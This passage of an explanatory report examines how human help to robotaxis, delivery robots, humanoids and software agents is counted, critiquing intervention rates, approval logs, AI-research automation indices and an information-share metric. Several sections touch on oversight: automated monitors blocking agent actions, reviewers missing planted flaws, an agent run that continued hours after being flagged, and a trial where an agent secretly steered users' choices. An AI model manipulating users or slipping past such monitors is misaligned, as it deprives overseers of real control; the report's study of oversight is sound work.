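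Waymo's claim that the number is immaterial is harder to accept. In the same letter, Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to schedule enough staff, and that its software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile. It gives neither the starting rate nor the current one, so readers can't tell whether requests fell from ten a ride to five or from one in ten rides to one in a hundred.

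Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This shows that the software got better at obstacles relative to everything else, but not that the cars need less help overall. For example, if the cars made 100 requests a day in 2022, 90 would have involved obstacles and 10 would have involved other things. If the other requests stayed at 10 a day, obstacle requests would now be fewer than one a day, and the total would have fallen by almost 90%. If the total stayed at 100 a day, the other requests would have grown to 94.

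Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University quoted by Futurism, thinks companies hide their intervention rates because the rates would reveal how limited the systems are. That may be true of some companies, but one with a very low rate also has a motive for secrecy, since competitors could learn from it how few people the company needs. Refusals to disclose the rates are a good reason not to accept claims of near-total autonomy, but they are not evidence that the rates are high.

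### Wrong advice about a school bus

The companies also assured Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice, but it did at least once. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. A Waymo car stopped for it and sent remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

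The software can check some kinds of advice. For example, its sensors can detect a cyclist in a path that an agent suggests. In Austin, the software had queried an agent about whether the signals were active, presumably because it couldn't determine this with confidence, so it had little to check the answer against. Advice is most useful in such cases, but mistakes in it are also hardest to catch.

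Markey asks in his report whether the agent held a U.S. driver's licence, because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. This agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake.

One wrong answer doesn't explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses either. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether an earlier software recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents came after the date Waymo gave for full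 installation of its corrected software.

An intervention count would record the Michigan agent's answer as one short session among a great many. The removal test might count it as harmful, because the car had already stopped correctly and might have stayed there without the answer. The intervention rate therefore doesn't show how important the interventions are or whether they improve the driving.

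### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For years, the best-known public figures on human help came from California, where companies testing autonomous cars had to report disengagements. A disengagement was any time someone or something switched off the autonomous mode. Journalists and investors often divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

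California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in rules it announced on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements included precautionary and routine interventions, and so gave little useful information about safety. Suppose two companies each test identical software for 10,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over near every roadworks site, which they do 50 times. The other tells them to wait for a real problem, and they take over twice. The first company would report 25 times as many disengagements, even though its software is the same and its testing is more careful.

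The replacement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction or deterioration that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report it when a test driver takes over as a result. In the example, the 50 precautionary takeovers would no longer be reported. The new reporting also covers vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

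The new measure comes closer to counting only mandatory interventions, but it requires more judgement. Anyone could tell whether a driver had switched off the autonomous mode, whereas someone must now decide whether a malfunction was the reason. The industry had lobbied for the change, and the DMV accepted its argument that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The example of the two invented companies gives that argument some support, but outsiders can't easily check the new count, which replaced a simpler one.

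Neither measure was designed to count remote advice. A car that follows a remote agent's suggestion stays in autonomous mode, so it would not have recorded a disengagement. If it needed the advice because the road layout was ambiguous, that would not count as a malfunction either. Of the new measures, immobilisations may reveal the most about failed remote help, because they include cases where a person had to come and drive the car away.

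The DMV also distinguished remote assistants, who give advice, from remote drivers, who can do some or all of the driving. Remote drivers need individual permits. The department had proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants do not drive. Companies must still train assistants and keep records of their licences.

### Delivery robots and the choice of distance

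Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, has published more than most robotaxi companies about the help its robots need. *No dilly-dallying here* (Cho, 2025) reports that Baemin began delivering groceries in Seoul's Gangnam District in February 2025 with four wheeled robots called Dilly, which at first served buildings within 1.5 km of a warehouse. After nearly two years, more than 20 robots travel over 7,000 km a month and cover 99.2% of that distance without human intervention, according to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026).

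The 99.2% figure is a share of distance, although the headline presents it as a share of journeys. On an assumed trip of 1.5 km, the remaining 0.8% is 12 metres, about the width of a four-lane road. A person could therefore control the robot across one road on every trip, and no journey would be completed without help. The share of unaided journeys could be at most 99.2%, assuming trips of equal length, and only if staff drove a few robots the whole way and left the rest alone.

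The same mistake had appeared in August. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026), a Korea Times article about Baemin's operator, reported that 99% of the robot's "services" had needed no human help. Asia Today's *배민, 배달 로봇 딜리 신모델 B마트 배달 현장 투입*, a Korean report on the same announcement, made clear that this figure, too, was a share of total distance.

Reports can also claim more human help than their evidence supports. The full headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) adds that remote staff still steer the Seoul robot through "every crosswalk", but the article gives no evidence for this. 김 (2026), a Korean journalist, ordered a delivery and reported in *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 현관 문턱은 못 넘었다* that the robot could cross a nine-lane road, but did not say whether anyone had helped it. Such a road would be about 27 metres wide, so controlling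 the robot all the way across would take more than twice the average of 12 metres per trip, but that average can't show whether staff do this.

Baemin could settle the question by publishing the number of interventions per delivery, but it says only that the number has fallen to about an eighth of its initial level. That could mean a fall from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from one in every two deliveries to one in every sixteen.

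Baemin's staffing figures are more informative. One operator used to watch two or three robots continuously and can now oversee more than 20. Watching counts as work even when nothing goes wrong, so the early service needed 20 to 30 minutes of operator time for every hour a robot ran. At 20 robots per operator, that falls to 3 minutes, or 5% of the hour, which is still about six times the 0.8% of distance. Baemin attributes the gains partly to a new monitoring system that sends operators only the cases that need action, so some of the fall in human work came from organising staff better, not only from better driving.

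The customer also does part of the work. Dilly stops at the ground floor, so the person who ordered the groceries comes down, unlocks the compartment with a phone and carries them upstairs. A human courier delivering to the door would have carried them up. If the job is delivery to the door, the robot completes none of its deliveries alone.

Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 delivery robots in American cities, announced a new AI model for them in December 2026. Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a French translation of a Reuters report, says that human interventions fell by a third and speed in crowded places rose by more than 50%. It doesn't specify whether the drop in interventions is per mile, per delivery or per hour.

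The unit matters here because the robots also got faster. Suppose a robot in a crowded area used to travel 2 miles an hour and need 3 interventions per mile, or 6 an hour. If interventions per mile fall by a third and speed rises by half, the robot needs 2 interventions per mile at 3 miles an hour, which is still 6 an hour. Each supervisor would be as busy as before, although the robots would cover 50% more ground. If interventions per hour fell by a third instead, the robot would need 4 an hour, or about 1.3 per mile, which is 56% fewer per mile than before.

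### Humanoids in the home

Remote staff do far more of the work when a robot has to fold laundry or load a dishwasher. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid. For chores the robot hadn't learned, owners could book a session in which a 1X employee would control it through a virtual-reality headset. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo before the launch, a person in another room controlled every task she saw it do, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes.

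Someone standing in the kitchen might have done the task in 30 seconds, which would make the human time share 1,000%. Teleoperation moved the work to another room and made it take ten times as long. A customer might still pay for it, perhaps because they can't bend down or don't want a stranger in the house, but the robot has not saved any human labour.

1X planned to train its software on recordings from customers' homes, so the operator's five minutes at the dishwasher could both help the robot at runtime and produce training data. A company might reasonably treat part of the cost as an investment, but the human share of the work on that evening's dishes would be the same.

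Whether such a service can grow depends on how quickly the robots learn to work without teleoperation. An operator controls one robot at a time, so each hour of teleoperated chores takes an hour of an operator's time. If 10,000 robots each needed an hour of teleoperation a week, they would occupy 250 people working 40 hours each. By contrast, an hour of Waymo driving at an average of 20 mph takes at most about 3.5 minutes of an agent's time, because the software does the driving.

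Public demonstrations rarely show which of a robot's abilities are autonomous and which are controlled by people. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served drinks and chatted with guests, and Bloomberg later reported that people had been controlling some of their abilities remotely. If a robot walks by itself while a person speaks through it and moves its hands, it is autonomous at walking. An intervention count for the whole evening would hide that unless it counted interventions separately for each ability.

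## Counting human help to software agents

A software agent works on a computer, so its log can include every step it took and every time a person stepped in. Researchers therefore have much better data on agents than Senator Markey could get on robotaxis, but they still have to decide which log entries count as human help.

### What an agent's log records

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that people build around the model. To open a file or send an email, the model has to write a request, known as a tool call, for the scaffold to carry out. The scaffold returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

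Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to find out why the shop's website rejects Norwegian addresses and fix it. After 4 minutes the agent stops to ask whether it should allow Danish addresses too. The owner is at lunch and answers 48 minutes later. The agent works for another 2 minutes, until the owner notices it is editing the wrong page and interrupts with a correction. It then finishes in 6 minutes. Over the hour it makes 20 tool calls. Twelve of them only read files and run automatically. The other 8 need permission, and the owner grants 7 within seconds and refuses one that would have deleted old orders.

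| Log entry | At the shop | Possible measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3, lasting 4, 2 and 6 minutes | Average turn: 4 minutes | How hard the task was |
| Tool calls | 20, after 3 messages from the owner | Calls per message: 6.7 | How much each call mattered |
| Approvals | 7 granted, 1 refused | Share of requests refused: 12.5% | Whether the owner read the requests |
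| Interruptions | 1 | Interruptions per turn: 33% | Why the owner interrupted |
| Questions to the user | 1 | Questions per turn: 33% | Whether the agent needed to ask |

The owner intervened once if only interruptions count, twice if the refusal also counts, three times if we add the answer about Danish addresses, and ten times if we add the seven approvals. As with the robotaxis, comparing two agents makes sense only if both counts follow the same rule.

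Even "turn" has more than one definition. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) defines it as a run of activity between one human input and the next. If permission decisions count as input, the same session at the shop has 11 turns instead of 3.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of human work. The owner did perhaps five minutes of work, but the agent spent 48 of the 60 minutes, or 80%, waiting for the owner, who was having lunch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the same figure for sessions at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Waiting time is still useful because it shows how much people slow an agent down.

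### Longer turns and fewer interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of logs. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The API sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link separate calls into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy limits restricted what people could read.

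The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that users were also learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. That is plausible, but the length of a turn can change for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

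The length of a turn depends partly on the agent's speed. Anthropic recently released a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up all of a 45-minute turn, the same work would take 18 minutes in fast mode, with no more human help. An agent that divides a job among several copies of itself will also finish sooner, but a turn gets longer if the agent has to wait for slow software tests.

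The 99.9th percentile of turn length also depends on the mix of users. Suppose 1,000 out of a million turns last more than 45 minutes. If newcomers then add another million short turns, only one turn in 2,000 is that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls even though the original users haven't changed their habits. Something like this may explain the decline after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks.

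Turn length also says nothing about the work people do afterwards. A 45-minute turn might produce a finished program or a tangle of code that takes a developer three hours to check. (It is also different from the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes, which is based on how long tasks would take a person.)

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are closer to a measure of human help. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same months, so the drop probably wasn't due to people giving up on the results. But the amount of work in a session can change. If the average session had shrunk from an hour to half an hour, interventions per hour would have risen from 5.4 to 6.6.

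### What users do as they gain experience

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

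Experienced users give the agent fewer approvals than less experienced users do but interrupt it almost twice as often, so whether they seem to help it more or less depends on which of the two is counted. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. At first they check every step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Later they let the agent run and have to step in when it goes wrong.

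Part of the change may come from users eventually altering a default setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually trusting from the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with helping the agent. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

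Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a count that omits questions misses much of the human help on the tasks where the agent needs it most. The answers vary in value. In 35% of these stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, which may require expertise. In 12%, it needed a password or other access, which the user must supply but which takes no thought.

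### What the API sample can't see

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

These are shares of calls, and a job can involve one call or hundreds. If one developer supervises a coding agent that makes 73 calls, while 27 automatic reminder services each make one unsupervised call to send an email, a person is involved in 73% of the calls but only one of the 28 jobs, or 4%. If the supervision were reversed, people would be involved in 27% of the calls and 96% of the jobs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and coding agents often make long series of calls, so they probably have a large influence on Anthropic's 73% figure. Anthropic acknowledges the skew but can't correct it by counting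 jobs, because it doesn't know which calls belong to the same job.

The sample also leaves out whatever happens after a call. For example, an insurer's agent might draft replies to customers and save them in a folder, where a clerk reads every draft and rewrites a third of them. Anthropic's records would contain the calls that saved the drafts but not the clerk's edits, which are made in the insurer's own software, so the agent would appear to be answering customers alone.

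The estimates can also be too high. When the researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, as can happen when an agent is screening a message that a person wrote. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement. That is reasonable for the involvement visible in a call, but the call wouldn't show the insurer's clerk, so the total amount of human help could be higher.

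### Who decides what to do and how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, rather than counting interventions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do and what counts as done) or execution (which files to change and what code to write), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

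It is better to report these two shares separately, because a combined human share depends on how finely one divides the work, as at the support desk. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, people would make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30% of the total. If the classifier had grouped the execution decisions into 10 larger ones, people would have made 9 out of 20 decisions, or 45%.

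A typical session had about four turns. If users interrupted 9% of turns, they would interrupt about once every three sessions. That is far less than the 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff. Either the staff had much longer sessions or the count of interventions included other things, such as answers to Claude's questions.

The study also shows that giving few instructions need not mean contributing little. Each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Measured by actions per prompt, the experts look less involved, yet only 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. These rates are adjusted for the type and value of the work, among other things.

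This comparison resembles a removal test of the user's knowledge, and it suggests that losing that knowledge would roughly halve the rate of verified success. However, Claude inferred both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert just because the session went smoothly.

### Whether an approval is a contribution

The shop owner's seven approvals had no effect on the finished website. An agent that didn't have to ask would have done the same things a few seconds sooner. The owner's one refusal saved the shop's order history. Counting all eight decisions equally would hide that only the refusal changed the outcome.

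An approval that never changes anything adds little to the result, but a reviewer can't know in advance which requests will need changing. It therefore makes sense to test the whole practice of reviewing instead of each approval:

1. Record every action that the agent submits for review, and whether the reviewer approved it, changed it or rejected it.
2. Divide the number changed or rejected by the number reviewed.
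3. Have someone else judge a sample of the changes and rejections, to see whether they made the result better.
4. Add some deliberately flawed actions, in a setting where they can do no harm, and count how many the reviewer catches.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 actions, of which 10 would do damage. The reviewer stops 9 of those but also wrongly rejects 20 harmless ones. The rate of changed or rejected actions is 2.9%, and most of the rejections are mistakes. But if one damaging action does as much harm as losing 100 useful ones, the review prevents harm equal to losing 900 useful actions and loses 20.

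Measuring a low rejection rate requires a large sample. A reviewer who rejects one action in 100 on average still has about a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row.

The planted flaws are necessary because a rate near zero could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewer isn't looking. If two reviewers have each approved 1,000 actions without a change, and one then catches 18 of 20 planted flaws while the other catches 1, only the first is providing much protection. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for the staff who oversee agents at AI companies. They cite American airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. They also warn that people may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many flaws reviewers normally catch.

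People do not always form their own view of what they approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants used an AI agent that had been secretly assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. One can't say how much the agent swayed them without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. But if it swayed them often, anyone measuring the human share from a log of their decisions would credit people with choices that the agent had largely made.

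When people review an agent's actions afterwards, the timing matters. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A log would record a prompt human review, even though most of what the agent did in that time would have gone ahead.

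An approval that has no effect on the work can still matter for responsibility, because it identifies someone who could have refused. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI involved and where they didn't, and placed the answers on a five-level scale (*You Shall Not Pass!*, 2026). At the third level, the AI's work takes effect only if a developer approves it, while at the fourth it takes effect unless a developer vetoes it. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf at all. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that a company might keep an approval step that almost never changes anything so that someone is accountable for the result. Such a step may not satisfy a legal requirement for human involvement.

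### Scoring autonomy from code

Collecting logs requires running the agent, which can be expensive or dangerous if it is untested. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose reading the agent's orchestration code instead, the part of the scaffold that determines which tools the model can use, what happens after each step and when a person can intervene. They score the code on impact (what the agent can affect) and oversight (how people can check or stop it). They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on a few applications.

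In early versions of AutoGen, one setting determined whether the program stopped for human input at every step, only when it was about to finish, or never. An inspector can find that setting quickly. The list of tools usually also shows whether the program can spend money, delete files or send messages.

An agent's code shows what it is allowed to do, including actions that are missing from its logs because it hasn't taken them. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $10,000 without approval, but the largest refund it issued last month was $50. The agent looks harmless in the log, and only the code shows how much damage a mistake could do. The code can also show a review step that the model's provider can't see, such as the insurer's folder of drafts waiting for a clerk.

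An inspector can't tell from the code alone how often a person steps in, or whether that person pays attention. Claude Code is the same program for a beginner who approves every action and for an experienced user who has switched approvals off, so the inspector would give both the same score. The inspector would need each user's settings to tell them apart, and the logs to find out how often each one interrupts.

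If the code requires approval for every payment but the log contains payments without approval, somebody has found a way around the rule. Comparing the code with the log is therefore more informative than relying on either alone.

### Public records of automated moderation

Few agent logs are public, but the European Union publishes a very large set of records about one kind of automated decision, content moderation. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send the statement, without personal data, to a database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record shows whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

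Anyone can use the database to calculate a platform's share of fully automated decisions without access to the platform's internal systems. However, the database contains only decisions to restrict something.

Suppose a platform's software screens a million posts. It deletes 900 by itself and sends 200 doubtful ones to moderators, who delete 100 and keep 100. The database records only the 1,000 deletions, 90% of which were fully automated. Yet people made the final decision on 200 of the 1,100 posts the software flagged, or 18%. If the software would otherwise have deleted all 200, the moderators changed the outcome for the 100 posts they kept, none of which appear in the database.

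Platforms choose the labels themselves, and "partially automated" is a broad one as well. It could apply to a moderator who spent ten minutes on a difficult case with a program's help, or to one who clicked through the program's suggestions, one every few seconds.

The Act partly remedies this by also requiring platforms to report how many complaints users made about moderation decisions and how many of those decisions the platform then reversed. These figures give a rate of changed decisions, but only for decisions that users disputed.

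### How much of AI research is automated

AI companies have begun to measure how far agents have taken over their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which takes its name from an American database of occupations, divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates each one from 0 to 5:

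- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up.
- **2:** AI assists with parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close human direction.
- **4:** AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
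- **5:** AI works autonomously from start to finish, with little or no human involvement.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic applied the scale to Slack messages and other internal work records. The company found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

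Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, wisely kept "leads" in quotation marks, because a person still supervises and approves the work at that level. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude "also" collaborates on about 90% of the staff's work, but the 90% includes the 26%. Claude therefore collaborates without leading on about 64%.

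None of these figures is a human share, because the levels don't specify how much a person contributes. Suppose people account for 10% of the work at level 4, 50% at level 3 and 90% below that. With 26%, 64% and 10% of the work at those levels, the human share would be about 44%. If people account for 5%, 20% and 70% instead, it would be about 21%. Both sets of numbers fit the descriptions of the levels.

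The ratings are uncertain too. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries its own risks.

An average over the whole company can also hide where the automation is. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equal tasks and AI leads 26 of them. Those 26 could be spread across every project, with people closely involved in each, or they could make up one complete line of research, from choosing experiments to interpreting results. Pistillo and colleagues are most concerned about the second case. They want companies to report automation levels for each type of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

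*ZGCM-1* (2026), a smaller developer's report on a Chinese language model, comes closer to this by including ratings of AI autonomy from nine core contributors. They rated autonomy higher for running experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement. Nine people rating their own project is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the one in Claude Code, where users made most of the planning decisions.

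Anthropic also counted how often its monitoring systems stopped an agent. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Another system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which were sent to people. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people received at most one in a million of all the transcripts.

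That figure covers only one kind of human help, safety review. It leaves out the researchers who gave the agents their tasks and used the results, so it doesn't mean that people do a millionth of Anthropic's research. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents seldom do anything harmful or that the monitor seldom detects it. A human reviewer's rejection rate is ambiguous in the same way.

Automating a share of the work does not speed up research by the same amount, because the remaining work still takes time. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, one step after another, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the actual speed-up with access to internal evidence. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about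 risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because it is redacted, other researchers cannot fully check the assessment or try a different interpretation.

OpenAI reports workdays instead of levels. In November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues, which would make the human share of workdays 15%. But it is easy to run many agents at once. About 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician who had worked with them throughout would account for 0.01% of the total time, even if they had supplied the decisive idea.

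The share of code that AI writes has a similar weakness. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production systems, and that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all by hand. The same engineer would now ship 800 lines, of which up to 20%, or 160, could be handwritten. If both figures refer to the same code, people might be writing more code than before, even though their share has fallen from nearly 100% to 20%. One employee had written no code for about five months, so the average probably hides large differences between engineers. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines of code do not necessarily accomplish more.

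## Estimating the human share of a text, a program or a proof

Anthropic could average interventions over many coding sessions, but anyone estimating the human share of one essay or theorem has only that work and, at best, a record of the prompts behind it. They have to choose a quantity, such as information, lines of code or hours of labour, and estimate how much of it people supplied.

### How much of a text the prompt accounts for

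*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an information share, φ, for texts that a language model writes from a user's prompt. φ measures how much easier the text is to predict once the prompt is known.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In information theory, a token with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the information in the text is the sum of the information in its tokens.

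The calculation takes four steps:

1. Find the information in the text *y* when the model has no prompt: I(y) = −log p(y).
2. Find it again with the prompt *x* in front of the text: I(y|x) = −log p(y|x).
3. Subtract to get the mutual information, the part that the prompt accounts for: I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x).
4. Divide by the total: φ = I(x;y) / I(y).

Suppose a user asks for a very short story about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark. Where the word "lighthouse" first appears, its probability might be 1 in 1,024 without the prompt and 1 in 2 with it, so the prompt accounts for 9 of the word's 10 bits. A word like "the" carries about the same information either way. If the whole story has 300 bits without the prompt and 180 with it, the prompt accounts for 120 bits, and φ = 120 / 300 = 0.4.

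To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had language models polish the full text, or write a new one from only a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. φ fell as the writing models received less material, whichever of two models was used for scoring.

They also scored real conversations with ChatGPT. A conversation in which the user pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person, with "he" changed to "you", scored 0.929. Another user asked for a 50-word description, in simple English, of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse, and this conversation scored 0.161.

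Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and judged which of the two contained more human contribution. The majority judgment matched φ on 95.93% of pairs. However, the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements were on pairs that differed by less than 0.2, so agreement would probably be lower on pairs chosen at random.

The comparison also tests only the order of the scores. Squaring every φ would change the two conversations' scores to 0.863 and 0.026, but the annotators would agree with the scores exactly as often. The result is good evidence that a text scoring 0.9 depends more on its prompt than one scoring 0.2, but it doesn't show that a person contributed 40% of a story with a φ of 0.4.

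### What the information share leaves out

The formula counts the prompt as human work, no matter who or what wrote it. A student could have one chatbot write an essay, then paste it into another and ask for a light polish. The second chatbot's output would probably score about as high as the rewritten story, even though the student wrote only one sentence. Pasting in an encyclopaedia article would have the same effect. Xie and colleagues tried to inflate the score by telling the model to use rare words and to imitate human writing, but neither had much effect. They didn't test AI-written prompts as an attack, although their dataset contains many, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries used in place of human input.

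The measure also ignores selection. Suppose the user asks for 20 lighthouse stories and keeps the best one. Choosing one of 20 equally likely drafts supplies log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Counting these would add little to the 120 bits from the prompt, though the choice might be the difference between a dull story and a good one. Similarly, the user came up with the elephant-mouse, but the idea carries few bits because it takes only a few words to state. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality, and that selecting and editing AI output may matter for copyright.

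Editing can even lower the score. Suppose one of the story's sentences has 20 bits with or without the prompt, and the user replaces it with a stranger one that has 60 either way. The story now has 340 bits without the prompt and 220 with it. φ drops from 0.40 to 0.35 because the formula credits the machine with everything that can't be predicted from the prompt, including the user's own sentence.

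The human share also depends on the length of the output. If the user asks for a second page and the prompt doesn't help predict any of it, the human contribution is still 120 bits but the total might be 600, so φ falls to 0.2 even though the user has done the same work.

φ also depends on the scoring model. ChatGPT's probabilities aren't public, so the researchers scored its texts with Llama-3, a smaller model whose probabilities anyone can calculate. The ranking of the four kinds of prompt stayed the same across several combinations of models, but the scores can change. If the lighthouse story took only 250 bits under another model without the prompt, and still 180 with it, φ would be 0.28 instead of 0.40. Anyone who publishes a φ should therefore name the scoring model.

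A teacher or editor usually doesn't have the prompt. For such cases, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum a person must have contributed. They assume that a model with a suitable prompt produces fairly predictable text, and set a ceiling on its average information per token, about 0.55 in the paper's units for Llama-3. A text of 200 tokens could then contain at most 110 units from the model. If the text contains 275 units, a person must have supplied at least 165, or 60%.

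With the ceiling fixed, this estimate depends only on the text's average information per token. A person who writes a plain legal notice without any AI could score near or below zero. In four test collections, a randomly chosen human text scored higher than a randomly chosen AI text at least 95% of the time. That makes the estimate a useful detector on texts like those, but a good detector only needs to score human texts above AI ones, so a score of 60% could still be far from the real human share.

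### Lines, accepted suggestions and hours

A program's lines are easy to count, and version-control software often records who or what added each one. The share of lines written by people is therefore the most common measure for code, but it gives a line that took a week of thought the same weight as a closing bracket.

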